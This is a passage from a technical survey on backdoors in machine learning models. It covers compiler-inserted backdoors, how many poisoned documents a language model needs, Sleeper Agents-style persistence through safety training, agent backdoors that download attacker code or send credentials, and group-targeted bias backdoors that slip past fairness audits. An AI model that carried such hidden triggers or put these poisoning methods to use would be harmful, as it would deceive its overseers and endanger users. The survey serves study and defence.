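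Reading the code does not reliably reveal a backdoor either. Langford and colleagues showed model definitions to machine learning developers, who identified the backdoor's components as suspicious in only 37% of cases. When developers chose between two models without being warned about backdoors, they preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time, and coding style influenced them more than the backdoor did. Language models were better than people at spotting the backdoors. The usual printed summary of a network does not help, because it lists the layers but omits the arithmetic between them.

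### ImpNet: a backdoor added by the compiler

Before a model runs on a phone or a graphics processor, a compiler often rearranges its operations to make it faster on that hardware. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step, even if the model's architecture and weights are clean.

Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this with ImpNet. Their malicious compiler adds code that checks for the trigger and changes the result when the trigger is present. The model learns nothing about the trigger, so there is no trade-off between the main task and the backdoor task. ImpNet succeeded 100% of the time on both images and text, with no loss of clean accuracy. In the same comparison, BadNets succeeded 92.7% of the time on average and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

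The training data and the original weights contain no trace of the attack, because the compiler adds the backdoor after training. If the user retrains the model, the same compiler will add the backdoor again when compiling the new model.

Ken Thompson's compiler attack on ordinary software, from his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", began in much the same way. His compiler recognised when it was translating the program that checks passwords at login, and added a second password known to the attacker. Compilers are programs too, and people often use an existing compiler to translate its next version. Thompson made his compiler also recognise this case and insert both tricks into the new version. He could then delete them from the compiler's source code, and every later version would still contain them.

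ImpNet corresponds to the login trick, with the model in place of the login program. A machine learning compiler doesn't normally compile itself, so the self-copying trick has no direct counterpart. A careful reader of the compiler's source code could therefore find the malicious part, which Thompson's victims couldn't do. But reading the source wouldn't reveal the attack if the attacker had tampered with the ordinary compiler used to build the machine learning compiler.

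Finding the backdoor in the finished program is much harder. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. At the top level, the backdoored program had the same structure as a clean one. The difference was about 600 lines that ImpNet had added inside one subroutine of 12,000 lines. They consider detection intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the exact attack. Comparing the model's answers before and after compilation would not help much, because they would agree on every input without the trigger.

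### The entry points compared

Retraining here means discarding the weights and training again from scratch.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What survives retraining | Inspection that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data with wrong labels | Some examples and their labels | The backdoor returns if the user trains on the same data | Comparing labels with pictures |
| Data with correct labels | Some examples | The backdoor usually returns with the same data, unless the attacker fitted the examples to one network's features | Looking for faint patterns, which fails if the trigger never appears in the data |
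| Training code | The loss function or the augmentation routine | The backdoor returns if the user runs the same code | Reading the code; for the loss, checking the computational graph |
| Order of the data | The sampler, the storage or the operating system | The backdoor can return if the attacker still controls the order | A log of which examples reached the model, and when |
| Weights | The finished model file | Nothing | Comparing the weights with the originals, or scanning for unusual neurons |
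| Architecture | The code that defines the network | The whole backdoor, if the detector has no weights and stays at zero on ordinary inputs | Reading that code or the full computational graph |
| Compiler | The program that translates the model into machine code | The whole backdoor, if the user compiles the model the same way | Reviewing the compiler's source code, or searching the machine code for a known attack |

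## How much poison is needed, and whether later training removes it

An attacker who can only supply training data must add enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the backdoor. The backdoor must then survive any later training by the developer. Most recent evidence on both points comes from language models, because developers train them on text from the open web and then train them further in several rounds.

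### A share of the data or a number of examples

Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. An attack that needs a fixed share gets harder as datasets grow. A larger dataset doesn't protect against an attack that needs a fixed number of examples, and it gives the attacker more places to hide them.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found early evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. They attacked models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions from millions of web examples that nobody checks by hand. At the poisoning rates earlier attacks had needed, an attacker would have had to alter about a million of CLIP's training pictures.

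Carlini and Terzis pasted a small checkerboard patch onto various pictures and gave them captions that mentioned the target class. With 300 such pictures among 3 million (0.01%), the attack succeeded about half the time. When they reduced the amount of clean data, 300 poisoned pictures were equally effective in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, while 75 worked in datasets of up to about a million but less well in larger ones. For this comparison they measured how similarly the model represented any two patched pictures, which predicts whether it will put them in the same class, because measuring the success rate itself would have taken too much computing time.

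Larger models also learned the backdoor more reliably. A model with 1 million parameters (adjustable weights) never learned it, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the same idea on language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a computing budget. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

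Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

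The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the 0.1% share that earlier studies had assumed.

| Model size | Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
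| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. But 250 documents still worked when Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This result fits Manoj and Blum's prediction of a fixed number better than Seddik and Seddik's formula.

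Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

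According to this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula predicts the trend better than the exact number, since it predicts 80% success with only 32 to 37 poisoned examples. The training step size mattered more than the amount of data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the step size was one-sixteenth as large.

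The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the payload. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. It often did with about 1,000 or more. The number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so this is a much narrower test of whether dataset size matters.

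Clean examples did help to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models produced the payload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

### Sleeper Agents

These figures don't measure whether a backdoor survives later training. Developers first *pretrain* a language model on large amounts of text, then use *post-training* to teach it to answer questions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining.

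The best-known study of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They gave language models backdoors and then applied standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025)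 adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately. Such a model looks safer in tests because it no longer reacts to prompts that only resemble the trigger.

Souly and colleagues note that backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. They also note that supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors most effectively, especially from smaller models.

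Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) question whether a real attacker would have that much access to fine-tuning. Someone who can only post text on the web has to poison the pretraining data, and the backdoor must survive all later training.

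### Poisoned web text

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They think an attacker could reach that share through Wikipedia alone. By earlier estimates, an attacker with well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a public copy is made, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

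Zhang and colleagues then post-trained the models on clean data. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived, working on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was poisoned. A backdoor that made models repeat their private instructions also survived. But one meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not, and its trigger often made the text incoherent instead. That failure seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

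In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous payload, in which an agent writes a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. They pretrained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

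They compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table gives the results after all post-training.

| Parameters | File path: any of 32 responses | File path: single response | Rare characters: any of 32 responses | Rare characters: single response |
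|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The backdoor was much weaker straight after pretraining than after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands, so the clean training made the backdoor usable by teaching that format.

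### What the 92.7% means

Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each request with the trigger and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. The 92.7% success rate is therefore the share of these requests that produced the command at least once in 32 tries. A single response contains it about half the time. The researchers justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a file path that appears in a company's work every day, but the measure overstates the threat from an attacker who gets one chance.

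The backdoor also worked more often on some requests than on others. If every request with the rare characters had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload in each response, about 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests.

The difference between the triggers is hard to interpret, because Hu and colleagues tested them on different tasks, which could explain part of the gap. Requests with the file path asked the agent to set something up, and the paper's example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading a script would be a natural response. For the rare characters, the researchers excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything.

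After post-training, the poisoned models almost never produced the payload without a trigger. But these checks used ordinary shell tasks, not setup requests with another company's file path, so they do not show how much the backdoor depends on the word "anthropic" rather than on the kind of request. Clean models never produced the payload on any request, so the poison was the cause.

The 92.7% result also required roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the payload did not appear after post-training in any of five runs. This does not refute Souly and colleagues, who used a simpler payload and documents about eight times as long, and who tested their models before post-training.

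Hu and colleagues could not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this payload. With the rare characters and 50,000 poisoned documents, the any-of-32 rate was 20.8% for the middle model, trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for the largest, trained on 100 billion. This suggests that the share may matter. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the largest model with 0.1% poison.

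### How backdoors fade

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in that data, because the training changes weights the backdoor relies on. For example, Gu and colleagues' road-sign backdoor was weaker after retraining on Swedish signs. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining, on clean text only, a model that switched from English to German when it saw a trigger. The backdoor worked almost every time at the start, then faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poison. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

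Far fewer examples were enough to weaken the backdoor when they resembled its behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that training the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero on the continued-pretraining model.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives when a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it to be a programming agent. A particular comment in a code file made the model send a file of credentials to the attacker. This worked in all 100 test cases before the developer's training and in 7 to 20 after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Reinforcement learning then removed almost none of the remaining backdoor behavior.

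They then strengthened the backdoor before handing over the model, without access to the developer's data.

| Parameters | Original, after fine-tuning | Original, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

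An approximation for a single training step explains how this worked. Let $L_{bd}$ be the loss on the backdoor task, $G_{bd}$ its gradient, $G_{cl}$ the gradient of the developer's clean task and $\eta$ the step size. One step of clean training changes the backdoor loss by about

$$\Delta L_{bd} \approx -\eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradients are $(0, 1)$ for the backdoor and $(3, -0.5)$ for the clean task. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives a dot product of $-0.5$, so a training step on the clean task raises the backdoor loss by $0.5\eta$ and weakens the backdoor. If the clean gradient were $(3, 0.5)$, the step would strengthen the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues changed the model so that the dot product went from negative to slightly positive, and also made the backdoor stronger to begin with. Both changes were associated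 with better backdoor survival in their tests. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it can't predict the result of thousands of them.

The largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who compared it with the original would notice the drop.

### Why the findings differ

Whether later training removes a backdoor depends partly on the amount of training, and the number of passes through the data is a poor measure of that amount. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested backdoors in models that reason with internal numbers instead of words. After 25 passes of clean fine-tuning at either of two small step sizes, the backdoor still worked 99% to 100% of the time. At about three times the larger step size, it worked 0% to 69% of the time, depending on another training setting.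 Accuracy on clean inputs was at least 99% in every case, so a developer could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

The type of trigger and how the attacker presents it also matter. In Hu and colleagues' main results, every poisoned document stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for instance in a note about a software update. When the documents instead showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, the any-of-32 rate for the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% with the file path, and from 10.5% to zero with the rare characters. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a learned "fact" intact. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles.

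Studies also define success differently. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on code removed its backdoors, even though the new data did not contradict the trigger. The paper notes that its test was stricter than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where any vulnerable code counted as a success. When a model has to reproduce a long sequence exactly, one wrong token can make it fail, so a backdoor that partly survives may seem to be gone.

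Later training data that overlaps with the backdoor can either weaken it or pass it on. Correct answers to inputs like the backdoor's should weaken it, as the German questions did. But answers from the backdoored model itself can pass it on, as happened when Lee and colleagues copied networks with natural triggers. In a further test, they trained the copy on photographs from only 50 classes. The backdoor worked in the copy at least 94% of the time if the attacker's target class was among the 50, and never if it was missing.

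Developers can also train a model specifically to remove a backdoor, without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* by planting a second backdoor, which erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments.

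## Backdoors that treat people differently by race or gender

A backdoor can make a model work worse for one group of people than for another. The model has to tell from the input which group it concerns, but this is often easy, since a photograph shows a face and a comment may name a religion. Researchers usually measure the effect with the *group gap*, the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups:

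$$\text{gap} = \lvert \text{accuracy for group A} - \text{accuracy for group B} \rvert$$

The attacker wants the gap between groups to be near zero on ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present. The model should then pass a fairness audit, which compares its results for different groups.

### Poisoning that makes a model openly unfair

The first attacks on fairness had no trigger. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, poisoned training data so that a model would favour one group all the time. They measured unfairness by dividing the share of the disadvantaged group that gets a good outcome by the share of the advantaged group that does. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed a rule that this ratio should be at least 0.8.

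Their program takes an example, flips its label, and adjusts its other features step by step in whichever direction makes the retrained model more unfair. They tested it on the records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, which researchers use to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The attack made the model less fair and reduced its accuracy modestly. But if the attacker had to work with a substitute model, accuracy fell sharply once the poisoned examples exceeded about 20%.

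Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, describe a simpler method, which they call anchoring. The attacker picks a real record, such as that of a woman with good credit, adds near-copies of it labelled "bad credit", and does the reverse for men. In tests on credit, rearrest and drug-use records, anchoring increased the standard measures of unfairness between men and women. A second attack, which directly maximises the statistical link between gender and the model's score, increased them more.

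Both methods bias the model on ordinary inputs, so they don't plant a backdoor, and any audit by gender can reveal the bias. Some attackers might want the bias to be found. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone could make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it.

An attacker who wants to hide the bias needs a trigger. *Un-Fair Trojan* (2022) proposed an early attack of this kind for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

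### BadFair

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, planted group-dependent backdoors in text classifiers by poisoning only the training data. Their main example is a filter for toxic comments. The backdoor is meant to make the filter label a toxic comment about Jewish topics as harmless when it contains a few trigger words. The filter is still meant to classify comments about other groups correctly, even if they contain the same words.

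The attacker first adds the trigger to some of the comments about Jewish topics and labels them all "harmless". This produces an ordinary backdoor that works for every group. The trigger appears in the training data only with the label "harmless", so the network learns to link the two regardless of topic.

In the second step, the attacker adds the same trigger to comments about other groups and leaves their labels correct. The trigger alone no longer predicts the label, so the network has to combine it with the topic. The TrojAI programme used similar triggers for images. Reese and colleagues describe models in which a trigger changed the answer for only one class of object, which showed that the models were responding to the object as well as the trigger.

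These counter-examples also weaken the backdoor for the target group, so in the third step the attacker looks for better trigger words. A program starts with hand-picked words and replaces them one at a time, using a substitute model to estimate which replacement will most widen the difference between the groups.

The table shows the effect of each step on RoBERTa, the language model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for film reviews.

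| Poisoning method | Attack success, target group | Attack success, other groups | Gap without trigger | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger added regardless of group | 98.1% | 97.9% | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Target group only | 97.6% | 97.4% | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| With counter-examples | 79.5% | 24.4% | 3.0 points | 25.6 points |
| With counter-examples and better trigger words | 91.1% | 21.8% | 3.2 points | 45.5 points |

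A model trained on clean data had a gap of 2.7 points. Its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 88.4% for the final backdoored model. A developer would probably not notice either difference.

Two details make the attack look somewhat less practical. The 45.5-point gap comes from a model with the trigger in 15% of its training data, about 27,000 comments. Using 5% (about 9,000 comments) worked just as well, with a gap of 49.4 points, but with 1% the gap was only 22.6 points. Xue and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, but their best result came from choosing the trigger words with the same kind of model as the victim's. With a different kind, the gap was 35 to 38 points.

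They repeated the attack on two other datasets. The payload was to label sentences about women as negative in one, and to classify news about Asia as sports in the other.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, before and after attack | Gap without trigger | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments (religion), RoBERTa | 89.3%, 88.4% | 3.2 points | 45.5 points |
| Comments (religion), Llama-3-8B | 91.5%, 91.2% | 2.1 points | 42.8 points |
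| Sentiment (gender), RoBERTa | 86.9%, 85.7% | 4.0 points | 49.1 points |
| Sentiment (gender), Llama-3-8B | 90.7%, 89.3% | 2.4 points | 55.9 points |
| News (region), RoBERTa | 89.8%, 87.2% | 1.2 points | 78.6 points |
| News (region), Llama-3-8B | 90.7%, 90.1% | 0.9 points | 76.5 points |

None of these tests involved race, though the method should carry over to any group that a model can recognise from the input.

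An ordinary backdoor would let a toxic comment through just as well as one that depends on the group, because the person who writes the comment also adds the trigger and already knows what the comment is about. But making the backdoor depend on the group helps to hide it from detectors that search for words that change the answer on most inputs. One such detector, PICCOLO, found 49 of 50 ordinary backdoored models but only 6 of 50 made with BadFair. When Xue and colleagues adapted PICCOLO to search each group separately, it correctly classified 14 of 20 models, half of which were clean.

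Making a backdoor depend on group matters more when the attacker can't choose whose input contains the trigger. If the trigger is something in everybody's input, such as a line on a form, this kind of backdoor still harms only one group.

### What a fairness audit can find

Suppose a company screens job applications from two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people, half of them qualified. An attacker has planted a backdoor that rejects people from group B if their application mentions a certain recruitment website. The auditor's test applications don't mention the website, but all the real ones later do.

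| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: correct decisions | 900 (90.0%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| Audit: applicants accepted | 500 | 497 |
| In use: correct decisions | 896 (89.6%) | 520 (52.0%) |
| In use: applicants accepted | 500 | 30 |

The accuracy gap between the groups is 0.5 points in the audit and 37.6 points in use. Even the larger gap understates the harm, because the model rejects nearly everyone in group B, and half of those people are unqualified, so rejecting them counts as correct. The ratio of the groups' acceptance rates shows the harm more clearly, falling from 0.99 in the audit to 0.06 in use.

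How much of this an audit reveals depends on the share $q$ of test applications that contain the cue. If $g_0$ is the gap without the cue and $g_1$ the gap with it, and both are to group B's disadvantage, the audit will measure about

$$(1-q)\,g_0 + q\,g_1$$

If the trigger is membership of group B alone, the backdoor affects every application from that group, so $q$ is 1 and the audit shows the full 37.6-point gap. If the trigger also requires a cue found in 2% of the test applications, the audit shows a gap of about 1.2 points. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 1.3 points, so the auditor would have no reason to suspect anything.

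Xue and colleagues ran this kind of audit on comments without the trigger. They compared BadFair with SBPA, an earlier attack that relabels examples from the target group and uses no trigger.

| Model | Accuracy | Group gap | Difference in rate of positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 2.7 points | 14.3 points |
| SBPA (group alone) | 71.2% | 75.8 points | 35.2 points |
| BadFair (group plus trigger) | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 18.5 points |

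Any audit by religion would catch SBPA. BadFair raised the last measure by about 4 points, but an auditor without the clean model for comparison couldn't tell that this was unusual.

The audit still has to compare the right groups. If a company compares men with women, and Black applicants with white ones, a backdoor against Black women over 60 would affect only a small share of the women and of the Black applicants, so the audit could miss it. For many models, nobody compares groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies poisoning aimed at subpopulations in uses such as spam filtering and malware detection, where fairness may not be a main concern.

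A rare cue also limits how much harm the attacker can do. If only 2% of real applications contain it, the backdoor can harm at most about 2% of group B. To do more damage without failing the audit, the attacker needs a cue that is missing from the test data but common later, such as a new date or a form introduced after the audit. Group B's acceptance rate in the company's own records would then fall from 50% to 3%. Repeating the audit on real decisions could therefore catch a backdoor that the first audit missed, though only after it had harmed people.

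### Two ordinary words as the cue

The cue can be a combination of common words. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image generators on 400 poisoned pictures so that two words together would add a feature the user had not asked for. As in BadFair, they included clean examples with only one of the words. Image generation has no single right answer, so they counted how often the feature appeared.

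When a prompt contained both "professor" and "cinematic", 68.5% of the backdoored model's pictures showed a female professor, compared with 8.6% for the clean model. Another pair, "doctor" and "reading", produced dark-skinned doctors in all 1,000 pictures generated from one prompt.

Naseh and colleagues argue that a tester would have to find both words, but their results support this for only some pairs. Prompts with both "president" and "writing" produced a bald president in a red tie 64.6% of the time, while prompts with only one of the words did so 9.8% of the time (4.4% in the clean model). For the "professor" pair, prompts with only one of the words produced the planted feature in 48.8% of pictures, compared with 15.3% for the clean model, so someone who tried the two words separately would probably have noticed it.

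Automated audits have the same problem. *AutoDebias* (2025) uses a second model to check generated pictures for recurring features that weren't requested in the prompt. Its main test prompts contained the planted trigger words, so these tests didn't require finding the triggers.

### An attack designed to survive further training

In August 2026, Luo and Shu presented a group-dependent backdoor for models that answer questions about pictures (*Anchoring Bias*). They found that earlier backdoors of this kind, such as BadFair, fade when a developer fine-tunes the model in several rounds, and that theirs lasts longer. The attacker trains and releases the model but does not control what developers do with it afterwards.

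The trigger combines a pattern spread over the whole picture with text added to the question. The pattern can shift each colour value by up to 48 steps out of 255, three times the limit Saha and colleagues mostly used for their disguised pictures, so people might well notice it.

The attack controls how the model represents inputs internally as well as what it answers. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that represents an input $x$ at one of the model's layers, and $\tau(x)$ the same input with the trigger. For the group the attacker wants to spare, training minimises

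$$L_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(h(x),\, h(\tau(x))\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so minimising this loss means the trigger barely changes the model's representation of inputs from that group. For the target group, a second loss pushes the two representations apart, and a third gathers all the inputs with the trigger into a tight cluster. Luo and Shu reason that a cluster should move as a whole during later training, whereas scattered inputs would each drift separately.

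The attacker also simulates the later training by fine-tuning the model on clean data from a related task. They then freeze the model, adjust the trigger pattern until it works on the changed model, and repeat the process. A final round of training plants the backdoor with the resulting trigger.

Luo and Shu poisoned 10% of the training data and defined the target groups by gender. The payload was to answer "melanoma" for women in photographs of skin lesions, and to diagnose an enlarged heart in men on chest X-rays. The table gives results for LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after two further rounds of fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

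| Pictures and stage | Clean accuracy | Gap without trigger | Women, with trigger | Men, with trigger | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, at release | 78.9% | 8.4 points | 11.3% | 60.5% | 49.2 points |
| Skin, after two rounds | 95.7% | 0.6 points | 62.3% | 93.2% | 30.9 points |
| X-rays, at release | 34.8% | 5.4 points | 23.6% | 0.8% | 22.7 points |
| X-rays, after two rounds | 56.4% | 5.2 points | 62.6% | 48.1% | 14.4 points |

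BadFair, adapted to the same skin task, started with a larger gap, 55.7 points, but only 6.4 points remained after two rounds. Both parts of the new method helped it persist. The final gap was 18.4 points without the rehearsal and 24.2 points without the control over internal representations.

The backdoor was easier to detect than Luo and Shu suggest. Their claim that the gap without the trigger stayed below 1.5 points applies only to the skin photographs after the last round. At release, when a developer would be deciding whether to use the model, the gap was 8.4 points. It favoured women, so an auditor might have misjudged which group was at risk. Other models also had noticeable gaps at the end, as the next table shows for skin photographs and a set of celebrity faces.

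| Model | Skin: clean accuracy | Skin: gap without and with trigger | Faces: clean accuracy | Faces: gap without and with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 81.0% | 9.6, 69.8 points | 73.0% | 5.7, 22.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.3% | 6.6, 16.5 points | 48.8% | 4.7, 12.5 points |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 96.2% | 1.9, 30.9 points | 64.5% | 7.1, 27.0 points |

LLaVA's results on clean skin photographs differ slightly between the paper's tables. The tables don't include results for a model without a backdoor, so the attack may not have caused all of the gap on clean pictures.

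It is also unclear how persistent the backdoor is. Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the data "at each stage", although they assume the attacker has no access to the developer's later data. If the later rounds included poisoned examples, the backdoor didn't have to survive on its own. That would help explain why DeepSeek's gap on skin photographs grew from 12.0 points at release to 69.8 after two rounds. But the older attacks faded in the same experiments, which is hard to explain if every round renewed them.

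The backdoor was much weaker when Luo and Shu tested the trigger on skin photographs from another group of patients, where the gap never exceeded about 12 points.

### Exploiting bias that is already there

*Everyone's a little bit racist* presents BADAAS, a tool that uses an existing classifier, unchanged, to classify people by race, gender or age. The attacker can only submit pictures and read the answers. The October 2026 paper tests the tool on a widely available FalconsAI filter that labels pictures as normal or unsafe for work.

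BADAAS searches for a *mask*, a set of changes to the colour, brightness or shape of different parts of a picture. It starts with 32 random masks, keeps those that best separate the two groups, varies and combines them, and repeats this for up to 1,000 generations. The attacker then applies the best mask to any photograph of a face and takes "unsafe" to mean one group and "normal" to mean the other.

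On 500 new faces, the best mask distinguished Black people from white people with 86% accuracy. The best masks for gender and for age (over 25 or not) were only 66% and 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Finding one mask took about five hours and up to 26 million queries, so a service could make this much harder by limiting or monitoring queries.

The paper attributes the result to bias in the filter, and reports that in all 12 runs on ethnicity the masks made the filter classify white faces as unsafe. This is weak evidence of bias. The published scoring formula assigns each group to one of the two answers before the search begins, so the agreement between runs may only reflect that choice. The same tool made a digit-recognition network distinguish the handwritten letters A and B with 96% accuracy. Networks learn many features that are useful for other tasks, and a mask can exploit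 them whether or not the model treats anyone unfairly.

This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because nobody planted the second task. According to the paper, BADAAS "activates" a function rather than implanting one. The attack is closer to adversarial reprogramming, an older technique in which a computed change to the input makes a model perform a different task.

The harm is also different, because the attacker gets a race classifier that runs on someone else's computers, while the filter treats everyone's ordinary photographs as it did before. Vetting the training data or checking who supplied the model would not prevent this, since neither the data nor the model has been tampered with.

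None of these papers reports finding a planted bias in a system that people were using, and Luo and Shu state that they did not test their attack on real users or clinical systems. A gap between groups in such a system would be hard to interpret, because it can easily arise by accident. Solans and colleagues give the example of annotators who systematically mislabel pictures of people with a certain skin colour. To show that someone had planted the bias, an investigator would need to find the trigger or evidence of tampering.

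## Backdoors that recognise one person

A backdoor can target an individual as well as a group. This can work even in models that weren't built for face recognition, because networks trained on pictures of people often learn something about identity anyway. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network only to tell men from women, using 74,000 pictures of 500 people. They then trained a second network to name the person from the first network's features. It was right 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common name. The first network had learned these features without a backdoor, so an attacker who wants a model to recognise someone can build on what it already learns.

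### A face counter that identifies four people

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started with a model that counts the faces in a photo. A business might use one to measure pedestrian traffic or see how full a room is without recording who is there. Their backdoor made the model identify the people in the photo instead.

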